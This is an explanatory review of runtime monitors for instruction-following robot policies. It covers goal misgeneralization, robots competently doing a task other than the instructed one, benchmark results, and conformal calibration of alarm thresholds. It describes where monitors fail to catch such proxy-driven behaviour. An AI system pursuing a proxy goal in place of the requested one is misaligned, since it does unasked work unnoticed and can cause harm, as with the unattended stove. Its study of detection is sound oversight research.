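# Runtime monitors for instruction-following robots: can they tell when a robot is acting on a proxy?

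## What does it mean for a robot to act on a proxy, and what could a monitor see of it?

A runtime monitor is a program that scores a robot's behavior as it acts and can stop the robot, trigger another attempt or call a person. Engineers build these monitors mostly to catch robots that drop things, stall or thrash about. Robots that take instructions in ordinary language can also fail in a way that is harder to notice, by competently doing a task nobody asked for.

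Suppose a kitchen robot learned from recorded demonstrations, and every demonstration from this kitchen ended with the arm lifting the bowl. The owner now says "pick up the cup". The cup is in view and within reach, but the arm moves smoothly to the bowl and lifts it. In training, the instruction and the bowl always came together, so the demonstrations could not favour a program that followed the words over one that followed the look of the kitchen. Both would have produced the same motions. A *proxy* is a cue or goal that matched the instruction in training and that the robot follows in its place. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a simulated kitchen, where requests that named the plate sent the robot to the bowl, as in the familiar task of putting the bowl on the plate.

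### From instruction to motion

A robot's *policy* is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into motion. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) write the policy's input at time t as oₜ = (Iₜ, qₜ, ℓₜ), where Iₜ is the camera image, qₜ is the robot's readings of its own body, and ℓₜ is the text of the instruction. The output is an *action chunk*, a short run of movement commands for the next h steps. The robot usually carries out only the first few commands of a chunk, then takes new images and computes another chunk. In Darwish and colleagues' set-up, the policy π0.5 plans 50 steps ahead and executes 10 of them, about a second of motion, while an older policy, OpenVLA, computes a new action every tenth of a second. A *rollout* is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the end, and its *trajectory* is the record of observations and actions.

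Both of these policies are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Their builders start with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to connect words with pictures, and train it further to output robot actions, largely by imitating human operators. They hope the robot will inherit the network's grasp of language. But Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that recognising an object, choosing a feasible action and learning from its outcome are separate requirements, and that a task is complete only when the right physical effects have occurred, however plausible the action sequence looked.

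Why would a network that can read "cup" go for the bowl? Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, offer a way to think about it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action a, given what the robot sees (o) and the instruction (ℓ), splits into two factors:

P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o)

P(a | o) describes what the robot would tend to do if it saw only the scene. P(ℓ | a, o) describes how well the action fits the instruction. A kitchen allows many tasks, but demonstrations recorded there usually cover only a few. The scene alone then favours those few actions very strongly, and the instruction may not be enough to change the robot's choice. Fang, Feng and colleagues call this a *vision shortcut*. They reproduced it on a real robot arm with three identical white cups, giving the policy 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one each for the left and right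 cups. When told to take the left or right cup, π0.5 touched the correct one in only two or three trials out of ten.

The general pattern is older than these robots. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described a game-playing agent that could still get through new levels but no longer went after the coins it had learned to collect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to learning systems of any kind. In one of its examples, an agent in a 3D world learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that already does so. If the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it loses its skill and gets stuck near the edge of the map. If they instead replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still avoids every obstacle skilfully but pursues the wrong goal,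 following the bot and collecting one penalty after another.

Shah and colleagues count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if, viewed from outside, it performs some task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it. So "the robot pursued the bowl" means here that its motion was a good attempt at getting the bowl. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task, since otherwise the failure is one of capability. This condition can be partly tested in robots. When Fang, Feng and colleagues removed the habitual object from the scene but kept the new instructions, average task success across three policies doubled from 20% to 40%, so the policies already had at least some of the skill they had seemed to lack.

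### Two questions under one label

Researchers usually grade a rollout as either a success or a failure. This grade combines whether the robot pursued the instructed goal with whether it executed the motion competently. Separating the two gives four cases for the instruction "pick up the cup".

| | Competent execution | Poor execution |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the instructed goal | The robot picks up the cup. | The gripper goes to the cup and closes beside it. |
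| Pursues a proxy | The robot picks up the bowl without a slip. | The gripper goes to the bowl and knocks it over. |

Robots often go for the right object but handle it badly. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested policies in simulation. On average, a fine-tuned version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, brought the gripper close to the correct object in 84.5% of trials, grasped that object in 54.4% and completed the whole task in 30.4%. The first figure is generous, because it also counts trials in which the gripper passes near the correct object on its way to something else. Still, most failures came after the gripper had got close to the correct object. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which tested policies on a low-cost robot arm, reports that π0.5 had the lowest rate of semantic failures among them but a persistently high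 rate of execution failures. *APT* (2026) makes a similar distinction, sorting its trials on chained tasks into full successes, language-following failures and physical-execution failures.

The lower left cell is *wrong-task execution*, in which the robot competently does a task other than the instructed one, so an observer who had not heard the instruction would see little wrong. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the scene fixed and changing the instruction to name another visible and reachable object. They recorded which object the robot committed to and whether it finished the task. Dividing completions by committed attempts gives a measure of skill at the wrong task. In simulation, policies that committed to the object from the old instruction completed the task in roughly 80% to 97% of cases, depending on the policy. For the two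 policies that they also ran on real robots, the figures were about 92% and 96%.

Acting on a proxy is an awkward fit for existing monitors. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, divides failures into erratic ones, where the planned actions conflict from moment to moment, and smooth ones, where the actions are consistent but the robot stalls or drifts and makes no progress. A robot that lifts the wrong object acts consistently and makes progress, but on the wrong task. A monitor would count this as a failure of progress only if it measured progress against the words of the instruction. Smooth failures can still be harmful. Darwish and colleagues recorded one substitution in which a robot told to "put the rack in the stove" switched the stove on and left it unattended.

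A robot can also reach the right outcome by acting on a proxy. Suppose the owner says "pick up the bowl" and the robot picks it up because of how the kitchen looks, without using the instruction. Such a rollout has no cell of its own because from outside it looks exactly like one in the upper left cell. Fang, Feng and colleagues exposed such cases by deleting the instruction on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. On the tasks that vary the object, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.4% with instructions and 98.2% without. On LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one fixed scene and only the instruction distinguishes them, deleting the instruction cut its score from 97.9% to 10.0%. The near-perfect score on the object tasks was therefore almost no evidence that the policy used the instructions.

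*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) shows the same thing in two other tests. The robot still fetched the salad dressing when given random letters instead of an instruction. It also closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood when the salad dressing was missing from the scene.

The instruction still has some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with an unrelated sentence on the same object tasks, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. The words and the scene both influence the motion, but a single successful rollout does not show how much each contributes. The proxy becomes visible only when someone changes the request or the scene, and by then the robot may already be doing the wrong task.

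### What a monitor computes

At time t the monitor has the trajectory so far, τₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ). Bhardwaj and colleagues define a monitor as a function s that turns τₜ into a number, with higher values for rollouts that look less like successful ones. The designer picks a threshold δ, and the *alarm time* T is the first t at which s(τₜ) > δ. If the score never passes the threshold, T is infinite. Let H be the time limit for the task, and let Y be 1 for a good rollout and 0 for a bad one. Then:

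- detection rate = P(T ≤ H | Y = 0), the share of bad rollouts on which the monitor raises an alarm;
- false-alarm rate = P(T ≤ H | Y = 1), the share of good rollouts on which it does.

Darwish and colleagues' monitor, for example, compares where the policy's visual attention falls with the pattern from a successful run. On OpenVLA, it stopped 58 of 67 failed rollouts (a detection rate of 87%) and 3 of 63 successful ones (a false-alarm rate of 4.8%). The median stop came 10.3 seconds into a 20-second limit. An alarm is less useful after the bowl has left the table than before, so the assessment should also include time to detection. Bhardwaj and colleagues aim to minimise the false-alarm rate plus a weighted average of the time to detection. That average covers only the failures the monitor caught, so the formula doesn't penalise missed failures and the detection rate has to be reported alongside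 it.

Both rates depend on δ. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, the probability that a random bad rollout scores as more suspicious than a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three bad rollouts peak at scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two good ones at 0.5 and 0.2. The bad rollout scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With δ at 0.55, the monitor catches two of the three bad rollouts and raises no false alarms. To catch the third, the designer must set δ below 0.4, and the good rollout at 0.5 then causes a false alarm. Designers often choose δ by *conformal calibration*, which uses the ranked scores of past rollouts to bound an error rate under stated assumptions.

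All of these numbers are ambiguous because they rest on a single bit, Y, which records whether a rollout succeeded but not why. Suppose that 80 of 100 bad rollouts are fumbled grasps and 20 are wrong-task executions. A monitor that catches every fumble and none of the wrong-task executions has a detection rate of 80% but is useless against proxies. The mix can also be reversed. In most of the failures that the monitor of Darwish and colleagues didn't catch, the policy attended to the right object and then physically missed it. A detection rate therefore means little for the cup and the bowl unless we know which failures it includes. Successful rollouts can be misleading too. If a monitor correctly detects that the robot fetched the right object by relying on the look of the scene, the usual scoring records a false alarm, since Y was 1.

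### What a monitor has to go on

While the robot runs, a monitor can have access to the camera images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own body, the actions the policy proposes, and the policy's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output). Bhardwaj and colleagues sort monitors by whether they use the visual input, the activations or the proposed actions. A monitor's input limits what it can catch. For example, a score computed only from the images cannot distinguish a requested bowl from an unrequested one, unless the bowl itself is unusual. Activations may carry more information, but a monitor can use them only if its operator has access to the policy's internals.

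No monitor has access at deployment to the test that decides success in a simulator. A simulator holds the exact position of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether the cup is on the plate. Even in a simulator, someone has to write a check for each task. Darwish and colleagues had no checks for the 87 new instructions they generated for a simulated kitchen, so people had to review the rollouts. In a real kitchen, the monitor must infer the outcome from partial evidence. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact uncertain, and that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp.

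Simulated studies can also give a monitor other advantages it would not have in a real kitchen. The main results of Darwish and colleagues rely on the simulator's own outlines of each object. When they replaced these with outlines from an image-segmentation model, but kept the simulator's outline of the gripper, the detection rate fell by at most five percentage points. This suggests that the detection rate did not depend mainly on the simulator's object outlines.

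Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing test. An outside judge, often a separate vision-language model, checks whether the video matches the instruction. Uncertainty scores measure how widely the policy's proposed actions spread, or how much they conflict from one moment to the next. Instruction-dependence checks run the policy again with the words changed or removed and measure how far the actions move. Progress estimates compare how far along the task the robot seems to be with how far a successful run would have got by then. Help requests let a person decide when more than one reading of the instruction, or more than one next step, remains plausible.

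## How often do robots do a task other than the one they were given?

Current policies nearly always do what the instruction asks on the tasks they trained on. π0.5 succeeds in about 97% of its LIBERO rollouts, but such a score is little evidence that a policy follows the wording of the instruction.

Fang and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF (CF for "counterfactual"), which keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but replaces each instruction with another task the robot could physically do there. The 50 new tasks fall into four suites. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks aimed at objects that were background in LIBERO, CF-Object has 10 that name a different object, CF-Long has 10 multi-step tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD has 15 with objects that never appeared in LIBERO training. Each policy attempts each task 50 times.

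The benchmark records whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether the robot completed the instructed task. It separately records the same two things for the old task, which the policy learned in that scene.

| Policy | Touched instructed object | Completed instructed task | Touched old task's object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
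| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

These figures are averages of the four suite scores, and the two "touched" columns can overlap because a gripper may touch both objects in one rollout. π0.5 completed the old task more than four times as often as the instructed task. Results varied between suites. X-VLA, a smaller policy, completed the instructed task in 47.6% of its CF-Long rollouts and the old task in 9.1%, but it never completed the instructed task on CF-Object.

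The table also shows that π0.5 completed the old task in about 93% of the rollouts in which it touched the old object, but completed the instructed task in only about 43% of those in which it touched the instructed object. The robot was more competent when pursuing the old task, so a monitor that looks for clumsy motion would tend to interrupt the rollouts in which the robot was attempting the instructed one.

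The results have held up so far. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) re-ran three of the four suites with π0.5 and got success rates of 24.7%, 5.6% and 6.5%, compared with the original 24.4%, 5.8% and 6.9%.

Removing the old task's object from the CF-Spatial scenes helped every policy. The average share of rollouts that touched the instructed object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 1.1% to 14.4%. The old object's presence had clearly been drawing the arm toward it, but OpenVLA-OFT still failed in most rollouts without it.

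A robot in someone's kitchen won't necessarily do the wrong task 61% of the time. LIBERO-CF uses requests that the policies had little or no practice with in those scenes, as Darwish and colleagues did with their generated kitchen instructions. The everyday rate depends on how often people make such requests. None of these benchmarks measures that frequency, although the value of an alarm depends heavily on it.

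### Success with no instruction at all

Policies differ in how often they can complete a task from the scene alone. When Fang and colleagues deleted the instruction from the original LIBERO tasks, average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.

Deleting the instruction at test time can overstate how much a policy relies on it, because a policy that has never been given a blank instruction may fail just because the input is unfamiliar. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training policies without instructions from the start. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the policy trained without language succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts and the one trained with language in 47.8%. On LIBERO, the policy without language did about as well on the object tasks (99.6% against 98.8%), somewhat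 worse on the spatial and long tasks, and far worse on LIBERO-Goal (9.8% against 97.4%).

π0 is an odd case. It did worst with a blank instruction, which suggests that it relies on the words more than the other two policies do. Yet on LIBERO-CF it still completed the old task in 45.0% of rollouts. A policy can depend on its instruction without doing what the instruction asks.

### Why imitation produces the shortcut

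Lian and colleagues explain the vision shortcut with an inequality from information theory. Let v be what the robot sees, ℓ the instruction, and a the demonstrated action. The *conditional entropy* H(ℓ | v) measures, in bits, how unsure an observer is about the instruction after seeing only the scene. If every demonstration in a kitchen lifts the bowl, H(ℓ | v) is 0. If 95% lift the bowl and 5% lift the cup, it is about 0.29. With sixteen equally common tasks, it is 4 bits.

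Now let the observer watch the action too. The uncertainty that remains is H(ℓ | a, v), and the reduction is the *conditional mutual information* between instruction and action:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v)

Uncertainty about which instruction someone gave can't fall below zero. The subtracted term is therefore at least 0, which gives

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ), the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action once the scene is known. If training penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the demonstrated action, then H(a | v) is the lowest average penalty the policy can reach from the scene alone, and H(a | v, ℓ) is the lowest it can reach with the instruction as well. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the lowest possible average penalty by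 the difference between the two, which the inequality limits to H(ℓ | v). In the 95-to-5 kitchen, that increase is at most 0.29 bits per demonstration, though the resulting robot may get every request for the cup wrong.

π0.5 and many similar policies train on a squared error instead, so the identity between cost and information isn't exact for them. The reason for the small penalty is the same: the scene already predicts nearly everything about the action. Lian and colleagues also compared training losses on two large collections of demonstrations from varied scenes, and got 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it. They call these comparable, which seems generous, since the first is more than half as large again. Language was evidently worth something there. But the policy without it had still fitted its training data fairly well, and it then scored close to 0% in a visually different simulator.

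Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculated a closely related entropy for LIBERO in *RoboFollow*, counting tasks instead of instructions, and got 0.88 bits. Almost all of it comes from LIBERO-Goal, which makes up a quarter of the benchmark and has ten tasks in one scene, so it contributes a quarter of log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits. In the other three suites, the scene alone almost completely determines the task.

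### Scenes in which the words are necessary

The obvious remedy is to train in scenes where many tasks are possible. RoboFollow does this in simulation, with 75 training tasks that share six scene set-ups, so knowing the scene still leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task. At each stage of a task, it gives an Intent score for whether the policy went for the right object, place or branch of the instruction, and a separate Execution score for whether the policy physically completed the stage. A fifth of the score depends on the robot doing nothing unrelated after it has finished.

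The vision shortcut largely disappeared, with π0.5 averaging an Intent score of only 12.3% when it had no instruction. When it had instructions, its scores depended on how much the test differed from training. The averages below cover the benchmark's four families of scenes.

| Change from training | Intent | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Objects or scene state changed, same instruction | 56.0% | 52.8% |
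| Same layout, new combinations of familiar words | 38.5% | 35.7% |
| Both | 36.1% | 33.4% |

In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, Execution scores stay within a few points of Intent scores throughout, so most failures come from choosing the wrong thing to do. *From Intention to Execution* found the reverse, but Guo and colleagues deliberately used simple objects and practised movements, so the mix of failures in a benchmark depends partly on its design.

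π0 gave the starkest result. On tasks about spatial relations, its Intent score fell from 98.2% to 0.0% when the objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same. It had learned to use the words, but apparently as a label for a familiar motion.

In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different gap, between approaching the named object and lifting it. They trained π0.5 on simulated pick-and-place scenes with several plausible targets, then tested it in 100 new six-object scenes, changing only the instruction. With the original wording, the gripper came near the named object in 74% of rollouts and lifted it in 48%. When the instruction named another visible object, the figures were 72% and 53%, so changing the instruction did redirect the arm.

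Other rollouts used instructions with no unique right answer. One version said only "object", another was empty, and a third named something that wasn't there. The gripper came near some object in 99% to 100% of these rollouts and lifted one in 64% to 66%. Coming near an object is easy with six on the table, and these rollouts ran longer than the others, which inflates the lift rate. Even so, the robot lifted something in about two thirds of the rollouts where the named object was absent, so the instruction influenced which object the robot took but did little to stop it from taking one.

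### Policies that follow the words to the wrong place

A policy can also rely on a proxy opposite to the vision shortcut, using the instruction to select a familiar motion and largely ignoring whether the scene still calls for it. If every demonstration of "pick up the soup" reached for the same spot, a policy can fit the data by learning that the word "soup" means that spot. Looking for the soup then does little to improve the fit, because the instruction already nearly determines the motion.

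In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) had people label 381 simulated rollouts of π0.5 in which either the instruction or the scene had changed. The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of rollouts, did what the change required or came close in 27%, and produced no coherent motion in 4%. Some changes were mild enough that the familiar behaviour was still correct. When those rollouts are excluded, the robot followed a familiar behaviour in 87% of the remaining 291. A second person labelled 117 of the rollouts and agreed on whether the behaviour was familiar in about nine in ten.

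The scene alone can't account for these choices. In one test in LIBERO-Goal's shared scene, altered instructions led the robot to do a third task, neither the old one nor the requested one, in 21 of 30 rollouts. The robot usually adjusted when the experimenters moved the target by 10 cm, so it wasn't just replaying a recorded motion. They then put a different object in the target's usual place and shifted that object by 10 cm. In all nine rollouts, the robot used visual feedback to follow the wrong object to its new position and picked it up.

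Zhang and colleagues devised a test that separates the two proxies. They kept the scene but asked for a different object, which was no longer where it had been in training. A policy using a vision shortcut should go to the location of the scene's old task, one that ties words to places should go to where the requested object used to be, and one that looks for the object should go to the object itself. With OpenVLA-OFT and two smaller policies, the gripper first closed at the old task's location. With π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most rollouts, π0.5, it first closed at the requested object's former location.

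This makes LIBERO-CF's results harder to interpret. If the old task's object happens to be where the requested object was in training, both proxies lead the arm to it. The benchmark's count of reversions shows how often the robot did the old task, but not always which proxy caused it.

Zhang and colleagues also studied attention inside π0.5. When they moved an object, the network's attention from the object's name to the image shifted to the new position, but the arm mostly went to the old one. A monitor that checked only whether the network attended to the right object would have raised no alarm. On a strict count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 rollouts. Blocking the route from words through the image to the action reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from words to action raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the policy without the direct route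 still reached the object in 199 of 200 rollouts, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the conflict between the two routes.

Chen and colleagues found that LIBERO-PRO's released code took the instruction from a file name, so in tests with changed wording, the policy received the original instruction while the simulator checked for the new task. This error may affect other results from the benchmark that depend on altered wording, possibly including the random-letters test. With the error fixed, π0.5 still scored only 11.0% on requests for a different object, compared with 90% for a scripted program that was given the location of every object.

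### Turning up the influence of the words

If language has too little influence on the action, one could amplify it. Fang and colleagues do this while the robot runs, with a method called *counterfactual action guidance*. It computes one action with the instruction, a(v, ℓ), and another without it, a(v), and then exaggerates the difference:

a* = a(v) + ω · (a(v, ℓ) − a(v))

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the gripper would move 10 cm toward the bowl without the instruction and 4 cm toward the bowl with it. The instruction has then shifted the motion 6 cm toward the cup. With ω = 1.5, the setting for π0.5, the shift grows to 9 cm, but the gripper still moves 1 cm toward the bowl. The method can only enlarge an effect that the instruction already has.

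On LIBERO-CF, guidance that dropped the text for the second action raised π0.5's success at the instructed task from 13.2% to 16.8% and cut its completions of the old task from 60.9% to 43.5%. When the second action came from a separately trained policy without language, the figures were 21.7% and 36.2%. Even with this improvement, the robot did the old task more often than the instructed one.

Zhang and colleagues found that guidance can make performance worse. It lowered π0.5's success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. When they moved the soup, guidance reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the others went to the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. The difference between the two actions contains both the pull toward the named object and the pull toward the place that name used to lead to. Any monitor that uses this difference as its score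 has the same problem, because a large difference shows only that the instruction affects the action, not that it directs the robot to the right object.

LangForce instead changes training, adding a reward for actions that reveal more about the instruction than the scene does, log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v). This raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on four simulated tasks. The inequality also limits this method, since the average reward can't exceed H(ℓ | v), which leaves little to gain when the scene already reveals the instruction. Even in RoboFollow's richer scenes, Guo and colleagues found no improvement over a similar policy trained without the reward.

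### How far the real-robot evidence goes

These benchmark rates all come from simulation. The most detailed real-robot counts come from Fang and colleagues, who ran π0.5 on a Franka arm in eight tabletop scenes, including the one with three white cups. Each scene had one well-practised task and two with a single demonstration or none. Adding up the results for those 16 less-practised tasks gives 160 trials. The robot completed the instructed task in 61 of them and a different task in 47. As in simulation, it was often skilful at the wrong task. It finished 47 of the 54 attempts in which it went for a wrong target, compared with 61 of the 104 in which it went for the right one.

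One of those instructions was just to put the apple on the tray. In eight of ten trials, the robot did so and then added the banana, as in its demonstrations. A monitor that stopped checking once the apple was on the tray would have passed all eight.

Other real-robot results are more limited. In a pilot by Guo and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials on trained instructions and 6 of 40 on new ones, but the two sets of tasks differed, and the totals don't separate wrong choices from failures to carry out the right one. Zhao and colleagues placed similar-looking objects around the target. With the best of four training sets, the robot moved its gripper to the named object in 34 of 50 trials.

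Chen and colleagues ran the clearest real-robot test of whether the training data causes this problem. They trained π0.5 on 400 demonstrations on a UR5e arm, either all in one layout or spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different reaches. With one layout, the robot succeeded in 40 of 40 trials at familiar positions and 3 of 40 at new ones. With four layouts, it succeeded in 37 of 40 at familiar positions and 30 of 40 at new ones. Training on matched pairs of demonstrations from different layouts raised success at new positions to 35 of 40.

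## How is an alarm threshold set, and what does conformal calibration guarantee?

A monitor's score has no natural unit. One monitor may output a number between 0 and 1, while another sums its suspicion scores for as long as the robot moves. The designer therefore has to choose the threshold δ from the scores of rollouts whose outcomes are known. Setting δ at the level that 95% of past successes stayed below can produce noticeably more than 5% false alarms when there are few successes. Conformal calibration corrects for the small sample, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the technique assumes nothing about the model and very little about the data.

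### Ranking past successes

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, *split conformal prediction*. The same ranking step can give a robot planner a set of plausible next actions, but a monitor needs only a threshold. The designer fixes the scoring method, then collects n successful rollouts that played no part in building it. Let α be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The designer sorts the n scores and sets δ to the k-th smallest, where

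k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm when a new rollout scores above δ.

Suppose that the new rollout is also a success. *Exchangeability* is the assumption that the calibration scores and the new score could swap places without changing their joint distribution. Independent rollouts under unchanged conditions satisfy it. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score only if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − k places, so

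P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Ties between scores can only lower this probability.

With 39 past successes and α = 0.05, k is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the threshold is the 38th-lowest score, which is the second-highest. A new success exceeds it only if it ranks first or second among all 40 scores, which has a probability of 2/40, or 5%. With 20 past successes, the threshold is the 20th-lowest score under the conformal formula but the 19th-lowest under the uncorrected 95% rule. A new success would exceed the 19th-lowest score with probability 2/21, or 9.5%.

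For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the designer needs at least 19 successes. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest of their scores. With 18, the threshold would have to be the 19th-smallest of 18 scores, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. Real robotics experiments can run into this limit. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) had only 12 to 14 successes in each calibration set for their real robot arm, which ruled out any target much below 7%.

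The ranking argument holds regardless of what the score measures. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. A monitor that drew one random number per rollout would have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but it would also detect at most 5% of failures. *SAFE* (2025), which trains a small network to predict failure from a policy's internal activations, gives a less obvious example. LIBERO stops a rollout when the robot succeeds and otherwise lets it run to the time limit. A monitor that only measured elapsed time would therefore separate successes from failures perfectly, and conformal calibration would give it a valid threshold.

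The argument requires the designer to choose the score before calibrating. *SAFE* uses the same held-out rollouts to choose the network's settings and to calibrate its threshold, so the score already depends partly on the calibration data. The effect is probably small, but Podolinsky and colleagues avoid it by using separate rollouts for training, choosing a model, calibrating and testing.

### One threshold for a whole rollout

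A runtime monitor computes a new score every time the policy plans. In Podolinsky and colleagues' main simulated benchmark, this happens every 0.4 seconds, so the monitor could raise an alarm at any of 50 steps in a 20-second rollout. If the designer set a separate threshold for each step with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Scores at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so the real figure would be lower, but this calibration would not guarantee a rate near 5%.

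The designer could divide α by the number of steps (the Bonferroni correction). With 50 steps, each threshold must keep false alarms to 0.1%, which requires calibrating on at least 999 successful runs. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to one of its baselines. It notes that even with its own methods, a guarantee for a whole episode requires wider safety margins.

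A less demanding solution is to reduce each rollout to one number before ranking. Let Mⱼ be the highest score that calibration rollout j reaches at any step. A rollout triggers an alarm at some point if and only if its maximum exceeds δ, so applying the ranking argument to the maxima bounds the false-alarm rate for the whole rollout. Podolinsky and colleagues call this *max-conformal* calibration.

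A constant threshold δ works poorly when normal scores change during a task, as they can. Suppose successful rollouts score around 0.5 during a delicate grasp but only 0.1 while the arm carries the object. If δ is high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp, a score of 0.4 during the carry won't raise an alarm, even though it would be highly unusual. One version of the *SAFE* monitor has this problem because its score is a running total, which rises even when the robot is doing well.

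*Functional conformal prediction* allows the threshold to change over time. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed the method for data that come as whole curves. *SAFE* uses a one-sided version, as do Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*. Let μₜ be the average score of successful rollouts at step t, and wₜ a measure of how widely they vary there. For each calibration rollout, the designer computes its largest deviation,

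Dⱼ = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ)/wₜ

then finds the conformal threshold q for these deviations and sets

δₜ = μₜ + q · wₜ

A rollout crosses this moving threshold if and only if its largest deviation exceeds q, so the ranking argument applies again, as long as μₜ and wₜ come from other rollouts. Suppose q is 2 and the spread is 0.1 during the grasp and 0.05 during the carry. The threshold is then 0.7 for the grasp and 0.2 for the carry, so the score of 0.4 now raises an alarm.

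The extra flexibility requires more calibration data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses 30% of its calibration rollouts to compute the average curve and ranks the deviations of the other 70%. With that split, a 5% target requires about 28 successful rollouts instead of 19. The paper averages its main results over targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, and a 20% target allows the monitor to interrupt one successful rollout in five.

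Darwish and colleagues use a different method to make do with fewer successes. Their alarm rule combines two measurements of the policy's attention and requires the deviation to last for a while. They give each success a single score for the whole rule, using a monitor built from the other successes. The ranking argument doesn't strictly apply, because the deployed monitor is built from all the successes, and they describe their 5% as a nominal target. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence against a learned safety condition as the robot moves, which bounds the chance of any false alarm in an episode without ranking rollouts.

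### Bounding missed failures as well

All of these methods calibrate on successes, so they can't bound the share of failures that the monitor misses. *Learn-then-Test*, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, can bound that share if the designer has recorded failures too. Podolinsky and colleagues applied it to VLA-TuG, a small network that takes a policy's internal activations and outputs a failure score and a predicted failure type. They used a vision-language model to label when each failure first became apparent in the videos. An alarm counts as early if it comes no later than that moment.

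Podolinsky and colleagues tested each of 181 thresholds against two targets, a false-alarm rate of at most α and an early detection rate of at least β. For each threshold, they counted the false alarms among the successful calibration runs and calculated how likely such a low count would be if the true rate were exactly α. They did the same for the failures without an early alarm, and took the larger of the two probabilities as the threshold's p-value. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the threshold meets both targets.

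Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. To limit this risk, the method starts at 40 preset points in the ordered list and tests successive thresholds from each point until one fails. It splits a 10% chance of error equally among the 40 starts, so a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 0.0025. The method then picks the passing threshold with the highest early detection rate on the calibration set. If none passes, it returns no threshold.

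With 80 calibration successes and a 20% target false-alarm rate, a threshold can pass this test only if it causes at most 6 false alarms among those successes, while max-conformal calibration allows 15.

Podolinsky and colleagues compared the three methods in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, a varied set of simulated tasks, each run with a different split of the data. The results below are for new rollouts of familiar tasks, with a false-alarm target of 20%. For Learn-then-Test, they also required an early detection rate of at least 35%. Its averages cover only the runs in which it returned a threshold.

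| Method | Runs with a threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Runs meeting the 20% target | Average early detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-conformal | 14 of 14 | 19.2% | 57% | 72.9% |
| Functional conformal | 14 of 14 | 18.0% | 79% | 54.4% |
| Learn-then-Test | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 100% | 58.1% |

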